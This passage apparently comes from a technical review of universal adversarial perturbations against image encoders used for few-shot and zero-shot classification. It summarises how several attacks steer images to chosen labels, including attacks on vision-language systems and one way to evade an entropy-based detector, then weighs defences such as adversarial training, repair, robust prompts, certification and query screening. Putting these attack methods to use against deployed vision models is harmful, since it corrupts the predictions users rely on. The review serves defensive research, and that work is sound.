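Running every encoder at every step would be slow, so the method picks the few with the highest value of

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between clean and perturbed features in encoder $i$, so it is high for encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool. The square root favours encoders that the method has rarely picked, where $n_i$ is the number of times it has picked encoder $i$ and $n$ is the total number of picks.

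Huang and colleagues define the ASR as the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes. A pattern with no effect has an ASR of zero, which makes the measure much easier to interpret than the few-shot figures. The next table gives some of the zero-shot classification results, in percent, averaged over the nine unseen encoders. The last column is the average over eight datasets. Meta-UAP is an older attack whose pattern here comes from three ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

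| Source of the pattern | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | ImageNet | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-UAP | 79.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 50.8 |
| One CLIP encoder | 72.7 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 48.4 |
| Pool of 16 | 86.6 | 46.8 | 56.0 | 69.2 |
| Pool of 32 | 86.9 | 50.4 | 62.8 | 73.6 |
| Pool of 64 | 87.6 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 75.6 |

Results on CIFAR-10 hardly change between 16 and 64 encoders because the attack is already near its maximum effect. If a classifier with 90% clean accuracy starts assigning every image to one of the ten classes, it loses 89% of that accuracy. STL10 also has ten classes, but the attack clearly improves there. STL10 is also harder to attack than CIFAR-10, as it was for AdvEncoder, which makes resolution a more plausible explanation for the gap between the two datasets.

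Most of the improvement comes from variety among the encoders rather than the method's rule for selecting them. With a pool of 16, a control that chooses encoders at random gives an average ASR of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the rule. Huang and colleagues call the reward behind the rule the primary driver of the method's success, but random choice already accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained over a single encoder. The attacker also doesn't need much computing power, since using one encoder per step works about as well as using all 16 and takes 0.3 GPU days instead of 8.

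The simple loss matters as well. When Huang and colleagues kept the pool of 16 but used the specialised loss of ETU, an earlier attack on image-text models, the average dropped to 48.2%. The choice of proxy seems to have a modest effect, smaller than that of the encoders, although Huang and colleagues conclude that it makes no real difference. When they replaced ImageNet with MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average fell from 69.2% to 65.4% and scores fell on all eight datasets, including by 9.5 points on STL10.

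A pattern made on a small convolutional network may still work poorly against a large transformer. In tests with single CLIP encoders, patterns made on ResNets did badly against transformers, while patterns made on transformers worked on ResNets. Meta-UAP's three classifiers were convolutional, yet it averaged 50.8% against nine victims, seven of them transformers. This seems to contradict the CLIP results, but the average comes largely from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, and Meta-UAP stays below 31% on four of the other five datasets.

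The same patterns also disturb systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. The pattern from the pool of 64 lowered caption quality scores by 25% to 64% across four such systems, and accuracy on questions about pictures by 4% to 67%. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) extends universal patterns to language models that receive several pictures at once, where the attacker controls only some of the pictures.

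### Where the pattern sends the pictures

Huang and colleagues list the labels that one CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, gives to perturbed pictures. It labels 99.2% of them "ray" on CIFAR-100 and 87.6% "ship" on CIFAR-10. The most common labels on Food101, a dataset of dishes, are cheese plate (16.7%), grilled cheese sandwich (14.6%) and cheesecake (12.4%). The most common label on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, is cheese factory (30.7%). The perturbation patterns look more like buildings to a person.

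These labels are the best available sign that a universal pattern moves pictures in a shared direction through CLIP's feature space. In each list of classes, the most common label seems to be the one closest to that direction. On ImageNet, however, the most common label, "jay", accounts for only 18.0% of pictures and the next for 3.4%, so the pictures are far from all collapsing onto one label. Label counts also don't measure how much of the movement is common to all the pictures.

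If the same thing happens in few-shot tasks, the attacker's results will depend on the user's classes. When a task includes a kind of cheese, the classifier might assign most queries to that class. If no class is close to the pattern's direction, the errors might be spread over several classes, or more queries might still be classified correctly. Averages over thousands of tasks would hide this difference.

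The direction of the perturbation seems to depend more on the encoders than on the attacker's images. Huang and colleagues generated perturbations from four CLIP encoders adapted to satellite imagery, and the perturbations resembled satellite images even when the attacker's images came from ImageNet.

### An attacker who knows the class names

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, consider an attacker whose knowledge is almost the opposite of that of the attacker in Hu and colleagues' study. This attacker has never had access to the victim model but knows the names of all its classes. The attack, UnivIntruder, uses one public CLIP model in place of the victim and tries to make the victim give every picture a label the attacker chooses.

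Write $g$ for CLIP's text encoder, $y$ for the label of a proxy picture $x$, and $T$ for a random change of scale, rotation and position. The score of class $c$ is

$$s_c=D\big(f_e(T(x+\delta))-f_e(x),\ \ g(c)-g(y)\big)$$

The first difference is how the pattern moves the picture's features. The second is the direction from the picture's own label to the name of class $c$. If the picture shows a dog and the target is "ship", training rewards movement in the direction from "dog" to "ship" and penalises movement towards the other names on the list. Subtracting the clean picture's features removes much of what is specific to the proxy data, which may look very different from the victim's. The random changes keep the pattern from depending on its exact position and size.

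Xu and colleagues attacked 85 models on four datasets. The highest success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10, 98.19% on CIFAR-100, 92.1% on Caltech-101 and 85.1% on ImageNet. A typical model may resist better. But a pattern with no effect would give only about one ImageNet picture in a thousand the target label, so the mistakes models make on unaltered pictures can't explain the 85.1%. They also report success rates of up to 84% on commercial image search services, so a digital pattern can survive the processing that at least some real services apply to uploaded pictures. None of the few-shot experiments tested this.

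The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study can't know the class names in advance. UnivIntruder suits an attacker who acts later and knows which five classes the user wants to tell apart, but not which encoder the user has downloaded. When CLIP can't recognize a class from its name, Xu and colleagues replace the name with as few as four pictures per class and still report success rates above 90%. In a few-shot setting, those pictures would amount to the attacker's own support set. However, the classifiers they attacked had been fully trained on their classes, so the results don't show how well the attack would work against a head fitted to a few images.

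### Steering towards a picture instead of a name

Lei and colleagues solve the problem of the missing class names by letting the attacker choose a target picture, $x_t$. Their generator receives each clean image and outputs noise $\delta(x)$ for that image alone. Training minimises

$$2\,\big\|f_e(x+\delta(x))-f_e(x_t)\big\|_2+\big\|\delta(x)\big\|_2$$

so the perturbed image's features move close to those of the target picture while the noise stays small. Whatever label the user's classifier gives to the target picture, the perturbed images should then receive it too. The attacker doesn't need to know what that label is.

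The table shows how often this works, in percent, averaged over ten ResNet-18 encoders that trained on CIFAR10.

| Attacker's pictures | Task: CIFAR10 | Task: STL10 | Task: ANIMALS10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100.00 | 93.35 | 60.83 |
| STL10 | 99.31 | 94.79 | 88.63 |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.43 | 95.43 | 97.74 |

The average success rate of noise tailored to each image falls to 60.83% when the attacker has CIFAR10 pictures and the user classifies ANIMALS10, a dataset of animal photographs, even though such noise should be much more powerful than a shared pattern. Success varies widely by encoder, from 21.20% for MoCo v3 to 98.25% for SupCon. The attacker's choice of pictures is clearly part of the reason for the low average, because STL10 pictures raise it to 88.63% against the same encoders and task.

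Larger or more modern encoders are also vulnerable. When the attacker used CIFAR10 pictures against the ANIMALS10 task, the attack success rate was 52.53% for a transformer trained with DINO and 67.67% for CLIP. With ANIMALS10 pictures, the rates on the same task rose to 86.73% and 99.41%. The CLIP table labels its rows as the user's data, but the accuracies only make sense if the rows show the attacker's. The DINO encoder was trained only on CIFAR10, so its results are weak evidence about the large DINO models that people download.

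Noise made on one encoder often worked on others. Lei and colleagues trained generators on four of the ResNet-18 encoders and tested each on the CIFAR10 task against encoders trained with other methods. Each generator's average success rate on encoders other than its own was between 56% and 81%. Individual pairs varied from 3.61% to 99.87%, so an attacker without the target's encoder couldn't rely on the noise working.

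Lei and colleagues argue that a single shared pattern can't steer such varied images to one target. To test this, they dropped the generator and optimised one pattern directly. With ANIMALS10 pictures, average success fell from nearly 100% to 34.94% on CIFAR10, 76.08% on STL10 and 9.13% on ANIMALS10. But this test both made the pattern shared and removed the network that produced it. Zhou and colleagues found that direct optimisation weakened even an ordinary universal attack. A generator that always receives the same random input, like FSAFW's, would isolate the effect of sharing.

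Results from Huang and colleagues also count against the general claim. They made shared patterns that steer pictures towards a phrase chosen by the attacker. Patterns from the pool of 64 succeeded on 80.4% of pictures, averaged over ten phrases, eight datasets and nine unseen CLIP encoders. But they had added the attacker's phrase to each list of classes, which no real user would do. In an ordinary few-shot task, the class nearest to the phrase might be a poor match for it.

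Success also depends on what counts as an unseen class. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) trained a generator, CD-MTA, to steer images towards pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, then tested it on the other 800. Like Lei and colleagues' attack, it makes separate noise for each image, and its limit is 16. It succeeded on 53% to 63% of images against the network that guided its training, but on only 6% to 11% against ViT, a transformer. The 800 classes were new to the generator but not to the guiding network, which had trained on ImageNet, whereas a few-shot attacker faces classes that are new to both.

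The harder test used classifiers trained on entirely different datasets, and success fell to between 3% and 21%. For comparison, an attack that sends every image to one class, whichever target the attacker requests, succeeds on 10% of requests in a ten-class task. CD-MTA scored between 9% and 13% on CIFAR10 and about 6% on STL10, so it had almost no control over the label on either. On CUB's 200 kinds of bird, where that single-class attack would score 0.5%, CD-MTA scored between 6% and 13%. This success rate is modest, but it is good evidence that the target picture influences the label on classes that neither the generator nor its guiding network had trained on.

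Gonçalves and colleagues also tested whether attacks keep pulling images towards the attacks' training classes. They targeted only the 800 new classes and examined the misclassified images. With random noise, about 20% of these landed in the 200 training classes, as expected from their share of the 1,000 classes. The figure was about 30% with two earlier attacks, CGNC and GAKer, and close to the random-noise level with CD-MTA. The same test would be useful for GAP and the 64-way starting version of FSAFW, because it would show whether their patterns push images towards base classes that are no longer options in a five-way task.

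### A direct test on few-shot CLIP or DINO

There seems to be no published test of a universal pattern on a few-shot classifier built on CLIP or a large DINO encoder, although CLIP research moves fast and one may have been missed. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' zero-shot tests, which add the pattern to the query images and compute the class vectors from clean phrases. Using clean support images instead of phrases would make this exactly the few-shot attack.

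Huang and colleagues have released their patterns as a collection called X-TransferBench, so a tester wouldn't have to train an attack. The tester could take one of the nine unseen CLIP encoders, draw five-way tasks, and classify the same queries using phrases, prototypes from one or five images, a linear head, tuned prompts and an adapter. Because the encoder, pattern and queries would stay the same, any difference in the accuracy lost would come from how the user adapted the model. DINO would need its own pattern, but training one with the cosine loss requires only the encoder and some unlabelled photographs.

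## Which defences help, and have they been tested on this attack?

Some defences greatly reduce the damage that universal patterns do to classifiers with fixed classes. Others protect few-shot classifiers against noise tailored to each image. No published test seems to combine a universal pattern, novel classes and adaptation from a few images, so nobody knows how well these defences would work against FSAFW.

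Who applies the defence matters, because the attacker in Hu and colleagues' study has the published encoder but not the user's changes to it. If a provider repairs an encoder and publishes it, the attacker can download the repaired weights and make a new pattern on them. If a user repairs a private copy, the attacker has only the old weights, and a pattern made on those is usually easier to resist. But the user has far fewer images to work with than the provider.

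### Training the encoder on attacked images

In adversarial training, the provider attacks the training images throughout training and adjusts the network to classify them correctly anyway. Usually each image gets its own perturbation. This is a harder test than a universal pattern of the same size $\epsilon$:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]\ \le\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

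The left side is the accuracy under the strongest possible attack on each image, and the right side is the accuracy under the strongest single pattern. The inequality holds because an attacker who can tailor the noise to each image could still choose the same noise for every image. Tests with tailored noise can therefore also be used to estimate a lower bound on accuracy under universal patterns, provided that the test attack was strong. A weak attack overestimates the left side, so the measured accuracy might not be a lower bound.

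Goldblum and colleagues (2020) brought adversarial training into meta-learning with a method called adversarial querying. In each episode, the model adapts to clean support images, the trainer attacks the query images, and the model's weights change to reduce the error on those queries. This matches the few-shot threat model well, since only the queries carry perturbations. A version aimed at universal patterns would use one pattern for the whole query set $Q$:

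$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{S,Q}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}H\big(h_{\theta,S}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the encoder's weights and $h_{\theta,S}$ the classifier after it adapts to the support set $S$. FSAFW already runs a similar loop with the encoder frozen, so a provider could reuse much of that loop.

Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025) present a newer robust few-shot method in *ANROT-HELANet*. Their network represents each class by a probability distribution instead of a single prototype, and compares distributions using the Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1. Training includes images with Gaussian noise and adversarial examples from FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. They report 88.1% accuracy at a perturbation factor of 0.05 and 68.6% at 0.25.

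A factor of 0.05 would be about 13 levels on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, slightly above the limit of 10. But the formula in the paper adds the perturbation to the network's feature maps, so the two limits may not be comparable. FGSM is also a weak attack, so these accuracies are a poor lower bound for universal patterns. The method covers novel classes and few-shot adaptation, but it still needs to be tested on a universal pattern, such as one from FSAFW.

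Only one result covers a universal attack on an adversarially trained encoder without a fixed task, and it is discouraging. Zhou and colleagues attacked a SimCLR encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet, with CIFAR10 as the user's task. The training made AdvEncoder's faint pattern only slightly less effective, and raising the size limit made the attack succeed again. By the inequality above, the encoder must also have been vulnerable to tailored noise of the same size on that task. Either its adversarial training was too weak, or the robustness it gained on ImageNet didn't carry over to CIFAR10.

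### Repairing a finished model

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, designed a repair specifically for universal patterns. They start by measuring how evenly the units in a layer share its activity. A softmax turns the activations into shares $p_k$, and the layer's entropy is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is lower when activity is concentrated in fewer units. Four equally active units give an entropy of 1.39, while one unit with 97% of the total activity and three with 1% each give 0.17. Universal patterns with a chosen target class lowered the entropy of deep layers, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that a few features dominate the prediction. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a photograph behaves like noise next to such a pattern.

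The repair changes clean images slightly, within the usual limit, to lower their entropy in a deep layer. It then fine-tunes the network to classify both the changed and the clean images correctly. This saves time because it doesn't involve making a universal pattern. The next table gives the average results in percent for seven networks in the targeted case and six of them in the non-targeted case.

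| | Targeted patterns | Non-targeted patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before repair | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Attack success after repair | 2.8 | 30.0 |
| Accuracy under attack before repair | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy under attack after repair | 69.3 | 62.6 |
| Change in clean accuracy | about −2 | −3.4 |

The targeted success rate is the share of images from other classes that receive the target label, while the non-targeted success rate is the fooling rate. The non-targeted column is the relevant one for few-shot learning because FSAFW aims for any error. The repair works less well against non-targeted attacks, and its effect varies between networks. The fooling rate fell to 26.7% for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, but only to 55.9% for VGG19. Even so, the average gain of 53 points in accuracy under attack is large compared with the 3.4 points lost on clean images.

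These results used patterns made before the repair. When Sun and colleagues made new targeted patterns on six repaired networks, success averaged 23.6% and reached 40.9% on one network. The average is far below the rates before the repair, but about nine times as high as with the old patterns. They report no such test for non-targeted patterns, though a provider who publishes a repaired encoder would need one.

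Sun and colleagues designed the repair for someone who receives a model from a third party, so a user could in principle run it. But it uses up to 5% of the labelled training set, about 60,000 images for ImageNet, which a provider has and a few-shot user doesn't. The repair also needs a complete classifier. A provider could use the base-class head, but all the tests used fixed classes, so they don't show whether the protection remains after the user discards that head.

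Some of the alternatives that Sun and colleagues tried show why targeted success alone can mislead. Selective feature regeneration, which inserts trained layers into the network to repair vulnerable features, cut targeted success to 1.1%. But accuracy under attack was only 46.8%, so more than half of the images still received a wrong label. They also tested TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, which cut targeted success to 2.2% and cost 11 points of clean accuracy. (The 81.6% accuracy they report for TRADES under attack is higher than the roughly 70% clean accuracy that this loss would leave on the six networks. That average may come from a different set of models.)

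### What a user can do with five photographs

A user on a 5-way 1-shot task has only five labelled images, while a network such as ResNet-18 has 11.18 million trainable weights, according to *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*. Adversarial training could easily make the network classify attacked versions of those five images correctly without changing how it classifies attacked queries. The user also has no spare labelled images to check whether the training worked or reduced accuracy on clean images.

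Adversarial training can be a poor defence even with much more data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their six networks on non-targeted adversarial examples, using as many clean images and attack steps as Democratic Training did. Targeted universal perturbations still succeeded on 45.5% of images, and clean accuracy fell by 16.8 percentage points.

Simpler measures don't seem to be enough either. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned whole MoCo v2+ encoders on a small amount of data (ten classes from each of four datasets), and AdvEncoder's patterns still worked well. The attack also still worked after they pruned the network at rates from 10% to 70%. Adding Gaussian noise of up to 0.03 (about 8 levels) to the images made little difference to the faint pattern, which isn't surprising because random noise averages zero and leaves the pattern in place. Zhou and colleagues give all these results as charts,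 without exact values, and none of the tests used few-shot tasks.

*AdaptGuard* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much more a user can do with more images. It considers a user who downloads a classifier and adapts it from one kind of picture to another, such as from clip art to photographs. The classes stay the same, and the user has many unlabelled images of them. A malicious provider makes a universal pattern on the original model and uses it against the adapted one.

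Their defence starts from a separate network with ordinary ImageNet weights instead of the downloaded weights. The user trains this network to imitate the downloaded model's predictions, a process called distillation. During this training, the user also attacks each image and trains the new network to give the same prediction as on the clean one. The size limit for these attacks starts at zero and grows to 4 levels, so that strong attacks don't disrupt the early stages. The user then adapts the new network as usual.

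The table shows percentage accuracies on OfficeHome, a collection of 65 classes in four visual styles, averaged over the pairs of styles. SHOT and NRC are adaptation methods, and UAP here means the original attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The limit for both attacks is 10.

| Adaptation and defence | Clean | Under UAP | Under GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT, no defence | 71.9 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
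| SHOT with TRADES | 70.6 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| SHOT with AdaptGuard | 68.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| NRC, no defence | 71.8 | 38.8 | 37.6 |
| NRC with TRADES | 63.9 | 56.7 | 52.6 |
| NRC with AdaptGuard | 68.6 | 67.3 | 65.5 |

With AdaptGuard, the UAP lowers accuracy by about one point instead of 27 or 33, but accuracy on clean images falls by about 3 points. TRADES does as well as AdaptGuard when the user adapts with SHOT, and loses less clean accuracy, but it does much worse with NRC. Changing the weights through adaptation alone also weakens an existing UAP, but not nearly enough. Accuracy under the UAP was 17.9% for the original model and 44.9% after SHOT.

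In an ablation of AdaptGuard on one OfficeHome task, accuracy under the UAP was 52.1% without a defence, 47.9% with distillation alone and 76.6% with the full method. The other two tasks gave similar results. A new network trained to imitate the old one seems to remain vulnerable to the same perturbation, and the attacked images provide the protection.

AdaptGuard uses many images of the right classes, which a few-shot user doesn't have. But distillation doesn't need labels, so the user could try it on public photographs, without using the five support images. The new encoder would have to imitate the old one's feature vectors, because there are no predictions for the novel classes to copy yet. Sheng and colleagues' results don't show whether this would protect novel classes.

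Another option needs even less training. A user with the encoder can make a universal pattern, measure its average shift $d$ in feature space, and remove that direction from every feature vector, for support and query images alike:

$$f_e(x)-\frac{d^\top f_e(x)}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

Any pattern that shifts all features along $d$ would then have no effect. The attacker's pattern may use a different direction, however, and removing several directions would also remove information that separates the classes. It would take little work to test this with patterns from different generators. (If the attacker's pattern reaches the support images as well, some of the shift cancels without any defence, but a user can't count on that.)

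### Robust prompts for CLIP

Textual prompt tuning does not change CLIP's image features, so a robust prompt has to arrange the class vectors so that typical perturbations change their ranking as little as possible.

APT, the obvious method, trains the prompt on attacked images. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that as this training continued, the loss on attacked images of the training classes stayed stable or fell, while the loss on attacked images of other classes rose. They attribute this to shortcuts, which are features that help against the attack on the training classes but not on new ones.

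Their remedy, ADAPT, trains extra "decoy" prompts that are supposed to pick up the shortcuts. The prompt that the user keeps has the loss

$$\mathcal L_{ce}+\beta\,\|t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar t,\bar t_d)$$

The first term is the classification error on attacked images. The second keeps the class vectors $t$ close to $t_H$, the vectors of ordinary handwritten phrases. The third penalises any overlap between the average class vector $\bar t$ and the decoy's average $\bar t_d$. The second term matters most. Removing it lowered accuracy on clean images of new classes from 38.98% to 34.14%, while removing the decoys lowered it to 36.43%.

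In the main test, each prompt was tuned on 16 images of every base class, then tested on base and new classes. The attack altered each image separately, using 100 gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 4. TeCoA is a version of CLIP made robust by adversarial fine-tuning, used here without labelled examples. ADAPT-M is ADAPT with learned prompts added to the image encoder as well. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over eleven datasets.

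| Method | Base, clean | Base, attacked | New, clean | New, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| APT | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |
| ADAPT-M | 56.82 | 28.52 | 41.39 | 17.76 |

ADAPT is much better than APT on new classes but slightly worse than TeCoA, which was given no labelled examples. Only ADAPT-M beats TeCoA on new classes under attack, by 1.6 points, and it is 0.8 points less accurate on clean images. The comparison leaves out ordinary CLIP, so it doesn't show the full loss of clean accuracy from starting with a robust model.

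These very low accuracies were measured under noise tailored to each image, which is a harsher test than a universal pattern of the same size. ADAPT should therefore keep more than its 15.65% accuracy on new classes, perhaps far more, against a universal pattern at a limit of 4. The results don't show whether this would hold at a limit of 10.

The new classes in this test also differ from the novel classes of a few-shot task, because the classifier is given their names but no example images. In a separate test, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues tuned on one image per class and tested on the same classes. ADAPT's accuracy under attack was only 1.9 points above TeCoA's and 0.9 above APT's. With so few examples, most of the robustness comes from the encoder the user starts with.

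### What a certificate would cover

All these results depend on the attacks that the researchers tried. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change a prediction. The usual method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. The label then can't change under any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

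$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since the user estimates $p$ from a finite number of votes, the guarantee holds with high probability.

Smoothing suits few-shot learning in some ways, because the user can smooth the adapted classifier without extra labelled images and the guarantee covers both universal and tailored perturbations, whatever the attacker knows. But the guarantee applies to one query and one fixed support set, so a new support set needs a new calculation. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if the one-shot classifier mislabelled the clean image.

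The main difficulty is that the certified radius $R$ is small. Even with heavy noise, a $\sigma$ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99.9% of the votes for one label, $R$ is only about 0.77. A pattern that changes every value of an 84 by 84 colour image by 10 levels has an $\ell_2$ norm of 5.7. The certificate would cover such a pattern only if it changed each value by at most about 1.4 levels. Stronger noise would raise this limit, but the encoder would have to recognise novel classes through that noise.

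### Screening the queries

An operator who can screen images before they reach the classifier can try to detect the attack instead. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* describes a CLIP model with an adapter and tuned prompts that labels each image as clean or adversarial. After training on 1,999 clean faces and 8,000 attacked ones, it was 99.80% to 99.87% accurate against each of eight attacks. When FGSM was the only attack used in training, accuracy fell to 94.47% on TIPIM, the most different of the eight attacks.

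"Universal" in the paper's title means that the detector should work for many kinds of attack. The experiments don't include universal perturbations. The images are all faces, and none of the attacks is designed to evade the detector. Its very high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a universal perturbation on images of birds or traffic signs.

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. If it misjudges 0.13% of images, clean or attacked, and one image in a thousand carries an attack, more than half of its alarms will be false. With a universal pattern, the operator can get around this problem by examining many queries together, because the same pattern appears in every attacked query.

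The simplest way to do this is to average the images:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i+\delta)=\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i$$

Averaging reduces the variation between pictures but leaves the pattern at full strength. Pixel values have a standard deviation of about 69 levels, according to the detector's normalisation constants, so the average of 100 unrelated pictures would vary by only about 7 levels, less than the pattern's 10. If the operator compares this average with the average of earlier, clean images, the pattern should begin to show. Noise tailored to each image would mostly cancel in the average, apart from any part the images share.

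An operator who has the pattern can detect it in a single image. The operator multiplies the image by the pattern, value by value, and adds up the results. The total is much higher when the pattern is present. For a pattern of random +10 and −10 values in an 84 by 84 colour image, the pattern raises the total by about 21 times its usual variation between clean images. Trained patterns have more structure, so the margin would be smaller. This could work for public patterns such as those in X-TransferBench, as long as nobody has resized the image.

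An attacker who knows the detector can try to avoid whatever it measures. Sun and colleagues tested this with entropy, which separates clean images from targeted universal attacks well in a ResNet50's deep layers. The clean images had an entropy of 7.1 and the attacked ones 5.62. When the attack also tried to keep entropy high, attacked images reached 7.07, while the success rate barely moved, from 76.4% to 75.9%. An entropy detector would have become useless at almost no cost to the attacker, although the repaired network still resisted these patterns. (Non-targeted patterns showed no clear difference in entropy on VGG19 even without this change.)

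Averaging is harder to evade without weakening the attack. The attacker could make the pattern fainter, but it would then fool the classifier on fewer images. Adding the pattern to only some queries leaves the rest unattacked. Switching between several patterns may require little more than extra preparation, but the operator can respond by collecting more queries.

The operator could also clean every image instead of looking for attacks. DensePure, one of the defences that Sun and colleagues compared, denoises an image several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote over the results. It cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 1.0%, but accuracy on unattacked images fell by 12.1 points and each prediction took longer. DensePure doesn't need the user's classes or labels, so it is easy to combine with a few-shot classifier. However, the tests used fixed classes, and denoising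 small 84 by 84 images may remove details that a one-shot classifier needs.

Defences against tampered support sets wouldn't help here. Tan and colleagues, for example, propose a detector that compares the support images of a class with one another. Under FSAFW's threat model those images are clean, so the detector would find nothing wrong even if every query image carried the perturbation.
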